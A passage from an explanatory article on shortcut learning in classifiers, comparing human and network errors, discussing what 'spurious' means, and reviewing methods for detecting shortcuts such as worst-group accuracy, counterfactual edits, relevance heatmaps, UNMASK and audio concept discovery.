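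This shortcut is harder to dismiss as a flaw in data collection than a metal token is. The correlation between the biomarkers is biological and may well hold at other hospitals. If it does, testing the classifier at a new hospital would not expose the problem. But a patient whose tumour has one biomarker without the other could still get a wrong prediction, which could lead to the wrong drug. The researchers conclude that the classifiers can't yet replace molecular testing but might help decide whom to test first.

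Equipment also continues to create shortcuts. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* examines shortcuts that arise from differences between two individual devices in an imaging method that combines light and ultrasound. Using a single device would not necessarily prevent them, because sensors wear out and engineers update the software. If a clinic scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers some months later, a classifier could separate the two groups by how much the machine had aged.

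## Would a person make the same mistakes, and is the human rule the right standard?

When a camera follows a bald head or a classifier fails to recognise a cow on a beach, people tend to say that no human would make that mistake. They assume that people and classifiers go wrong on different inputs, which researchers can test. They also assume that a classifier should use the features a person would use, which is a choice about goals and must be justified separately.

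### Shortcuts in children, students and rats

Young children rely heavily on shape to work out what a word applies to. In 1988, the psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones reported that toddlers who learn a new name for an object extend it to other objects of the same shape. Clark and Rescorla, who studied children's early vocabularies, described toddlers who stretch familiar words too far and call other round things "ball". This is much like applying the roundness rule to a word instead of to bouncing. The preference for shape lasts into adulthood. On images such as the cat with elephant skin, four-year-olds choose the shape about 90% of the time, nearly as often as adults, according to figures cited in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

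Students can pass a history exam without understanding history. In a paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe an imaginary student, Bob, who memorizes a chapter and so knows how many elephants Hannibal had, while Alice, who has spent weeks absorbed in the subject, doesn't. Education researchers call Bob's method surface learning, and it tends to raise scores on ordinary multiple-choice exams. Such an exam is like testing a classifier on familiar data. It asks the kind of question Bob prepared for, so you can't tell from his grade whether he understood the chapter.

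The same paper describes rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls. This was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, they could no longer tell the colours apart. The story is a good parallel to Clever Hans but much weaker as evidence, since its source is a conversation in the early 1990s that a researcher confirmed by email in 2019.

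People and animals evidently learn rules that work only under the conditions of a test, but the rules they learn may differ from the ones networks learn.

### Keeping to shape when another cue works better

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a network the same five new categories of figures. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. Both its overall shape and a second cue indicated its category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

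In one version, both cues were always right. In another, only 80% of the training figures had their category's shape, and the segments of the other 20% were placed at random. The second cue was still always right, so someone who used it would get 100% of the training figures right. Someone who went by shape and guessed on the random figures would get about 84% (80% plus a fifth of 20%).

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. To test what they had learned, Malhotra and colleagues showed them new figures that had the second cue but no coherent shape. When this cue was the patch, the segment or the patch size, people got 18 to 24% of the figures right, where guessing would give 20%, so they had learned nothing about the cue even though it was always right. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet relied almost entirely on that cue, and in most of the experiments it was close to chance on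 figures that had only the shape.

The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When colour and shape were equally reliable, 13 people used colour and 12 used shape. When colour was more reliable, 18 used colour. People generally learned only one of the two cues.

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether shape crowds out other cues in people, as an easy feature can in a network, by running an experiment with no useful shape. People scored 98.67% with whole-figure colour and 52.40% with patch size, but stayed at chance with the colour of one segment (21.47%) and with the single patch (17.47%). The network learned all four cues. In a last experiment, the researchers told people which kind of cue to look for, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one, and raised the bonus for good performance. After 300 training figures, people were still at chance on the segment and the patch.

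"Blindness" may therefore be the wrong word, because a red segment is easy to see once someone points it out. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people struggle to hold five colours or positions in working memory and match them to five categories, whereas a network has no such limit.

They also tested whether a network can acquire a lasting preference for shape. They taught the new figures to a ResNet-50 that had been trained on the repainted ImageNet photographs. It followed the second cue whenever that cue was more reliable, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. Training on the repainted photographs had apparently made the network rely more on shape without removing its access to other features, so a new task could change what it relied on. People's preference for shape didn't shift so easily, though they had a lifetime of practice behind it.

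Neither habit is better in general. People who can't learn the telltale patch will avoid a shortcut if the patch is like a hospital's metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but they will also miss a patch that is an early sign of disease.

### Failing on the same images

A person and a network can both score 95% and make entirely different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure of how much their mistakes overlap, called error consistency. It uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image, and compares how often the two match with how often they would match by chance, given their accuracies.

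Suppose that the roundness classifier and a person looking at photographs each judge 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the objects and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They would match on 90.5% by chance alone. Error consistency is the share of the remaining room that the observed match fills:

κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

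If the person makes the same 50 mistakes as the classifier, κ is 1. If the person is also fooled by the 25 putty balls but makes 25 other mistakes on objects the classifier gets right, the two match on 95% of the objects and κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. Here that share is 47%.

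Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen standard convolutional networks. On images combining one object's shape with another's texture, agreement (κ) averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was about the same, 0.066, between a person and CORnet-S, which was designed to imitate the primate visual system. CORnet-S agreed far more with ResNet-50 (0.711) than with any person. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the mixed images.

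These κ values need careful interpretation, because observers with different accuracies cannot reach a high κ. In the extreme case, an observer who makes no mistakes has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes some. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Even if a network with 54% accuracy failed on every silhouette that a typical person failed on, the two would match on only 79% of the images, so their κ can be at most 0.56. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their maximum κ is higher.

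The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated margins of error for an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted photographs. People agreed with each other more than with the networks. But the margins of networks ranked next to each other all overlapped, so the data could not establish which of the two was more human-like. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

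More recent results are mixed. *LAION-C* (2025) found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and a range of networks on a new set of distorted images, and describes the remaining differences as quite large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489, and the strongest current models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 with people.

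A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because each person makes some mistakes that others don't. A model that fails on the images most people find hard can match everyone fairly well. But accuracy alone doesn't produce this agreement. SigLIP, a network trained on captions, was more accurate than people on the grouping task, yet its successes had a correlation of only 0.53 with how easy people found each image, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

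Error consistency with people will become harder to use as a measure as networks improve. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that it must approach 0 as a network's accuracy on distorted images approaches 100%. A low value might mean only that the network has stopped making mistakes.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Some of the difference between people and networks may come from their earliest visual input. A network trains on sharp, colourful photographs from the first step, while a newborn sees blurred shapes with little colour and misses faint contrasts. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a figure are arranged, even after surgery to remove them. One likely explanation is that they missed part of the normal progression from blurred to sharp vision.

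Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to the age of 25, and degraded training images to match. In their main schedule, each pass through the training data corresponded to two months of life. The early images were blurred, almost colourless and missing faint detail, and later ones were gradually clearer. They tested the network only on undegraded images.

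On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. One version of the infant schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. Another raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The version with the strongest shape bias reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. On a smaller collection, it reached 0.94, compared with 0.32 for ordinary training.

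Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier researchers had mostly tried. With the middle version of the schedule, simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a network a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three kinds of development together. Strong contrasts mostly trace the large structure of an object, while faint ones carry much of its texture, so removing the faint ones makes shape the more available feature. Training a network on the same degradations in random order produced a lower shape bias.

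Part of this rise could come from worse recognition of textures. But Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden abstract shape. The ordinary network named the shape in 8.71% of them, and a network trained on the infant schedule named it in 36.21%. So the training improved recognition of global shape, though the network still missed most shapes that people find without effort.

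Lu and colleagues show that learning from photographs does not inevitably produce a texture bias. They do not claim to have copied the experience of an infant, who also moves, touches things, hears people name them, and learns from far fewer labels. Their results also don't show whether networks trained this way would, like people, keep relying on shape when a coloured patch predicts the category better.

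### Giving both sides the same constraints

A toddler who points at the moon and says "ball" may know that it isn't one but lack a better word. Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows, its competence, from what it does in a particular situation, its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and that many striking differences in behaviour could come from the conditions of the test.

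Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, as though surprised. They seem to know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. By contrast, a chimpanzee named Nim failed to master grammar even though people taught him sign language, which doesn't require a human vocal tract. His failure is therefore better evidence of a real limit.

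Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, one of which is to give machines human limits. A network reads every pixel of a file, while a person sees the picture on a screen and through an imperfect eye, so a change that fools the network may never reach the person's brain. One team therefore put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still made them mistake a cat for a dog. The altered cat had taken on doglike features, and people who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog too.

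Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which nobody would do spontaneously. But a network has to choose from its list of labels, so it cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a short list of labels too, people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

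In other cases, a fair test requires different materials for people and networks. People recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain point, and then their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

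Firestone accepts that some differences remain after such corrections. His main example is judging whether two shapes are the same or different, which is trivial for people. Nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance on it even after training. Even this example is less secure than it looked. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) revisited visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and found that, contrary to earlier suggestions, a network might not need feedback connections to solve them.

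Firestone's objection also applies to people's failures. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people might well have sorted the figures by the coloured patch if given a written key. Their failure would then reflect a limit of memory, not an inability to use the cue. The finding still matters because people have to learn most categories without a written key, but it describes how people learn under ordinary conditions, not everything they could do.

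Researchers make the opposite mistake when they score a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". The claim that people don't take shortcuts is a good example.

### What "spurious" can mean

Even a fair comparison would show only that people and networks use different features, not which of them is using the wrong one. Researchers usually call a correlation spurious when they think relying on it is wrong, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

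Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 65 papers on spurious correlations. They started from the statistical definition, in which a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. For example, high tides tend to come with bright nights because both depend on the phase of the moon. Someone could use the brightness to predict the tide reasonably well, even though it doesn't move the water. Bell and Wang found that machine learning researchers rarely stick to this definition, and instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds in new data, is one a person would use, or does harm.

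Grass as a cue for cows shows how much these senses differ. Grass is spurious by the statistical definition because a cow moved from a pasture to a beach is still a cow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, for example if every cow in a collection stood on grass and no other animal did. But the definition is awkward for photographs. A shaved cow is also still a cow, so its coat would count as spurious too, although few people would object to a classifier that used it.

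Relevance depends on the task. Grass is irrelevant to naming the animal, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the cows have enough to eat. Bell and Wang make the same point with an ImageNet photograph of a man holding up a fish, which is labeled only "tench" (a kind of carp). Everything except the fish is irrelevant to that label, yet a person would say the picture shows a proud angler. The list of labels someone drew up determines what counts as background.

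Researchers who ask whether a correlation holds in new data have to specify which data. Grass may be an excellent cue for cows on a dairy farm all summer and a poor one in a barn or on a beach. No correlation holds in every collection of images, so if a cue had to work everywhere, every cue would be spurious. We could instead call a correlation spurious only if it fails "in the conditions that matter", but somebody still has to decide which conditions those are, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify them precisely.

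A person would also use grass to some extent. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but a missing background affects them much less than it affects networks. By the human standard, a network may use grass but is wrong to rely on it so much. That standard assumes that all people see in the same way. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated and relatively rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere.

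A human rule can also be wrong. Most people who saw the two identical black balls, only one of which bounces, would expect both to bounce, as the roundness rule predicts. An instrument that measures elasticity works unlike any human eye, but it still supplies the intended feature. In medicine, the aim is often to do better than doctors, so a classifier that used only their cues would be disappointing.

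The harm a mistake does depends on how the classifier is used. A photo album that fails to find a cow on a beach harms nobody, but a driver-assistance system that has learned to expect cows only on grass may not recognise one standing on the road. A correlation can also be harmful even if it persists in new data. Bell and Wang mention an automated screening tool at Amazon that ranked women's résumés lower because most of the résumés it had learned from were men's. If a company keeps hiring mostly men, that pattern will hold in next year's data.

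The choice between these senses affects what engineers do when a classifier relies on a cue that doctors do not use but that works in every hospital. An engineer who cares only about performance on new data would keep the cue, while one who wants human-like reasons would remove it. The choice hardly matters for a pneumonia classifier that reads a hospital's metal tokens, because all four of the researchers' objections apply to it.

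### Patterns that people cannot see

Such cues seem to exist. Researchers can change a network's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people don't notice. Many of them assumed that these altered images, called adversarial examples, exploit flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often work because they change real features of the data. These features, which they call non-robust, predict the label well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

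In their best-known experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same for a whole collection of photographs, choosing the new labels at random. To a person, most of the labels were wrong, and only the invisible patterns still matched them. They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the patterns were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that systems trained only on such images did well on new natural ones.

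Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the removed features had helped with classification. The explanation also shows why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both networks learned the same patterns from the data. On this view, a network that uses a pattern people cannot see has made no error, because it was trained to predict labels and people only later added the requirement that the features be visible to them.

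Later work limits the claim without overturning it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights and don't correspond to any feature of the data. The patterns also may not be entirely foreign to people, who can guess a machine's labels for many adversarial images better than chance.

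A more serious reply is that the experiment shows less than the word "predictive" suggests. The new network succeeded on ordinary photographs from the same kind of source as the originals, and shortcuts by definition pass tests of that kind. Geirhos and colleagues therefore include patterns that are almost invisible to people among the possible shortcuts. Such a pattern could be a real property of cat fur, or it could come from the cameras, websites or file formats that photographs of cats tend to pass through before they are collected. Success on more photographs from the same source cannot show which.

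We therefore shouldn't reject a pattern just because people can't see it, or trust it just because it predicts the labels in one collection. Grass, which everyone can see, also predicts cows in the same collections. For both cues, someone has to specify where the classifier will be used and then test whether the cue still predicts the label there.

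## How can one tell that a right answer rests on a wrong reason?

An engineer who knows where people will use a classifier still has to find out which cues its answers depend on. The easiest check needs no new data. She sorts the test examples into groups by label and suspected cue, measures the accuracy in each group, and looks at the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. The roundness rule classifies 95% of the 1,000 objects correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it gets every putty ball and every rubber cube wrong.

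The calculation exposes the shortcut only because we grouped the objects by shape. Suppose about half of the objects in each of the four groups are red, and the engineer suspects colour instead. If she groups the objects by label and colour, about 5% of each new group are conflict cases. The roundness rule then scores about 95% in every group, so the worst-group accuracy is also about 95%, and she can't tell from the results that putty balls are a problem. To find a shortcut this way, someone has to name the right cue first and then record whether each test example has it.

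Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such records rarely exist in practice. They also found that rare groups make it hard to choose between versions of a classifier. A random tenth of the 1,000 objects contains only two or three putty balls on average. If it contains two, accuracy on putty balls can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single lucky answer can determine which version looks best.

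Where such records exist, they can show that a classifier is much less accurate on some groups of examples than it is overall. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which people also marked mentions of eight identities, such as religions and genders. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise the toxic comments. It was right on 92.6% of the test comments overall, but on only 59.0% in the worst of the 16 combinations of label and identity. The low score doesn't show why BERT did badly on that group. BERT may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, or the comments in that group may be harder to judge.

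### Breaking the correlation

A shifted test can help distinguish between these explanations if its examples break the link between the suspected cue and the label. In a new collection with equal numbers of rubber balls, putty balls, rubber cubes and bricks, the roundness rule scores 50% and the elasticity rule 100%. One misjudged putty ball would be weak evidence of a shortcut, since every classifier makes some mistakes, but a hundred misjudged putty balls and no misjudged rubber balls would be hard to explain without one.

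In practice, engineers often use whatever second collection they can get, which weakens the test. If the score drops, the classifier depended on something that differs between the collections, but usually many things differ, and the drop doesn't show which one was responsible. If the score holds up, the new collection may contain the same shortcut. For example, the roundness rule would score 95% again at a second toy shop that also stocks few putty balls.

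*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such second collections reveal reliance on shortcuts in programs that answer questions about a passage of text. All the programs had learned from one collection, SQuAD. The researchers knew of five shortcuts that work on it, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. They split SQuAD's test questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy each program lost on the second kind. They then ranked the programs by this loss and compared that ranking with the ranking by accuracy on each of five other collections.

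The measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings put every pair of programs in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. It was 0.81 for a collection called TriviaQA, which corresponds to agreement on about 90% of the pairs. For SearchQA it was 0.25, and for NaturalQuestions 0.09, or about 55% of the pairs. The ordinary familiar test on SQuAD reached 0.70, so two of the five shifted tests were much worse guides to shortcuts than no shift at all. (The familiar test may have had an advantage here, because the researchers measured reliance on the same SQuAD questions.)

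One reason is that the collections share shortcuts. A program trained on TriviaQA lost 15.3% of its accuracy on questions that SQuAD's shortcuts can't solve, compared with 3.2% for one trained on SQuAD. TriviaQA was also the best test of the five, so an engineer can't pick a good shifted test just by avoiding collections that lead programs to learn shortcuts. The study covers only five shortcuts, all described by earlier researchers.

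### Changing one thing

A counterfactual edit changes only the suspected cue in a single input, as when we moulded a rubber ball into a cube. Suppose a classifier says a putty ball will bounce. When we press the putty into a cube, the answer changes to "does not bounce", although the putty's elasticity has not changed, so the answer depends on shape. If we instead make a ball of the same size and colour out of rubber, the answer is still "bounces", which gives no sign that it depends on the material.

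A change in the classifier's answer after an input is edited is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy on a second collection, because the edit is meant to change only one thing. But the edit may leave traces that also affect the answer. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by swapping random patches of their COVID-19 X-rays.

An edit can also miss a shortcut when a second shortcut gives the same answer. For example, a classifier might answer "bounces" if an object is either round or brightly coloured. Moulding a bright rubber ball into a cube wouldn't change the answer, so roundness would seem not to matter, but the classifier relies on roundness when the ball is grey.

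Editing one input shows only how the classifier treats that input, so researchers repeat the edit on many inputs and count how often the answer changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" based on such a count. Researchers take inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier doesn't place in the category linked to it. They add the cue to each input, and the score is the share that switch to that category. If we could make every brick and book round without changing its material, the roundness rule would switch its answer on all of them and score 1, while the elasticity rule would switch on none and score 0.

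### Marking what mattered

Both kinds of test require the tester to already suspect a particular feature. Explanation methods are meant to identify such features by marking the parts of an input that most influenced the answer.

For the linear bouncing classifier, one can tell by adding up each feature's contribution to the score. After about 60 training steps, roundness contributes 2.7 to the score of a rubber ball and elasticity contributes 0.3. Roundness therefore supplies 90% of the total of 3.0, so the right answer rests mostly on the wrong feature. For a putty ball the contributions are +2.7 and −0.3, so roundness outweighs elasticity and the score is still positive, at 2.4.

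A neural network that classifies images has many layers between the pixels and the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used method, works backwards from the score to the pixels. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixels' shares add up to the original score, and the method displays them as a heatmap.

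Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied this method to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses well on the familiar test. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

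The researchers edited photographs and confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognize horses. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, that classifier's score for "horse" fell substantially, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

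Looking through thousands of heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes heatmaps for all the images in a category, shrinks them to the same size, groups similar ones together and shows a person the groups. For "horse" it found four:

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- a source tag in a wide photograph
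- hurdles and other riding equipment

It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of other photographs. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges showed sky, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

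Tags and padding are easy to spot on a heatmap because they occupy places where nothing relevant should be. A putty ball is a harder case. If a classifier that works from photographs predicts that the ball will bounce, a heatmap will probably highlight the ball, but the ball's outline, colour and surface are all in the same place, so the viewer has to guess which property mattered. Someone who expects the classifier to have learned about materials could be reassured by the highlighted putty. Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare.

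### Can an explanation reveal what nobody suspects?

In the horse example, anyone who saw a heatmap of a tagged photograph could see the problem. But an engineer may have only untagged photographs, or may not realise that a highlighted patch is suspicious. To test what happens in such cases, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a shortcut in some training sets by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one category. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

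The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When the bone-age images contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heatmaps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag, so they did point to a visible shortcut. The heatmaps did much worse with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

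But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. When normal bone-age networks were given tagged images, the similarity of their heatmaps to the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61, and for normal dog-breed networks it was 0.73 to 0.81. A bright patch on a heatmap does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, so an engineer who trusted it might try to fix a classifier that had nothing wrong with it.

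Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of network on untagged images, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. They concluded that these heatmaps would not alert anyone to the problem, but their results are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity on bone-age images was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own scale, so the two kinds of network produced different heatmaps. The difference would help only someone who had a clean network for comparison, and two clean networks might differ as much.

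*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. An engineer who has only one classifier, and no version of it without the shortcut, can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers with or without an explanation. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them were warned about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, the researchers also tested a method that measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, and one that lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

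The table gives the median ratings of the classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| Help given | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the faulty classifiers. The other explanations helped somewhat by making people more hesitant, but some of that hesitation extended to the sound classifiers. Unwarned participants who saw influential training examples also gave the sound classifiers a median rating of 3.

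The concept method is limited as a detector because its user must choose which concepts to test. For example, it can confirm that a classifier uses stripes only if someone thinks to test for them.

### Letting a program propose the suspects

Two tools from 2026 use language models to suggest which wrong reasons a classifier might be relying on. UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. Its main test uses pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions tend to use words like "never", so a classifier can do well by looking for such words and ignoring the first sentence.

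UNMASK first shows a language model unlabeled examples and asks it for surface patterns. The language model must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains a negation. UNMASK then runs the code on the whole training set and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.

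A feature can be linked to the right answer in the data without the classifier using it. The strength of such a link is often measured by an odds ratio. Among the 1,000 objects, the odds of bouncing are 475 to 25 for round objects and 25 to 475 for the rest, so the odds ratio is 19 × 19 = 361. This ratio is the same whether the classifier we train relies on roundness or elasticity.

UNMASK therefore tests the classifier in two further steps. It first checks whether the classifier gives a pattern's usual label too often in conflict cases, where the pattern is present but the correct label is different. For the patterns that remain, a language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the suspected label drops significantly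 across many of these edits, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical filter, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on film reviews as a control. Words such as "wonderful" predict a positive review, but the classifier should use them. The tool found many words strongly linked to the label and counted none of those it could test as shortcuts (0 of 5 in one collection and 0 of 8 in another). This is probably because an edit that preserves the sentiment has to replace one word of praise with another, and the classifier responds to both.

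A check of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. The paper also acknowledges that when several patterns occur in the same sentence, UNMASK removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a short piece of code, such as a topic or a writing style. It might well miss the news agency's house style that distinguished the genuine articles in Verma's fake-news collection.

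The main test is also easier than a search for unknown shortcuts. Researchers had described the shortcuts in these sentence pairs years earlier, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because others had already established which shortcuts these models use. The results can therefore be checked, but the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on descriptions of them. The results on CivilComments are more encouraging in this respect. Without access to the identity labels, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identities (it missed "male" and "female"), along with others that the labels don't include, such as frequent use of "you".

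### Listening for the cue

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, present a tool for auditing audio classifiers. It divides a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long and silences different combinations of them to find which ones the classifier's answer depends on. It keeps the most influential 10% of the pieces, and six audio-language models describe the sounds in them. Another language model summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per category as a few recurring sounds. The tool reports a sound if it appears in the descriptions from at least three of the six models.

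To test it, the researchers needed classifiers with known shortcuts. For example, they trained one classifier on recordings in which applause always came with laughter and another on applause without laughter. They did the same for four other pairs of sounds, then used a shifted test to confirm which classifiers had learned the shortcut. Recall here is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognises and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejects.

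| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | What the tool reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

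Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the tool clearly named it for three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", which might prompt someone to listen to the recordings but doesn't identify the problem. The classifier trained on dogs and clocks did equally well without the clocks, and the tool correctly didn't mention them. None of the accompanying sounds appeared in the reports for the classifiers trained without them.

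Someone still has to read the list and decide which entries are suspicious, and some entries are misleading. For the classifier trained on applause without laughter, the tool reported "beep" and "explosion" as well as applause. The researchers think the audio-language models mislabeled dense clapping as an explosion, and that music cut into short pieces sounded like beeps. They knew which sounds they had planted, but an engineer who didn't would have to investigate the beeps too, perhaps by adding music to other recordings and checking whether the classifier then detects applause.

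### A good average at a second hospital

The last way to look for an unknown shortcut is again to score the classifier by group, but to have a program find the groups. It starts from the finding that when researchers train many classifiers and test them on both familiar and shifted data, those that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too. This seems reassuring, because a shortcut should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data. Some researchers have therefore concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

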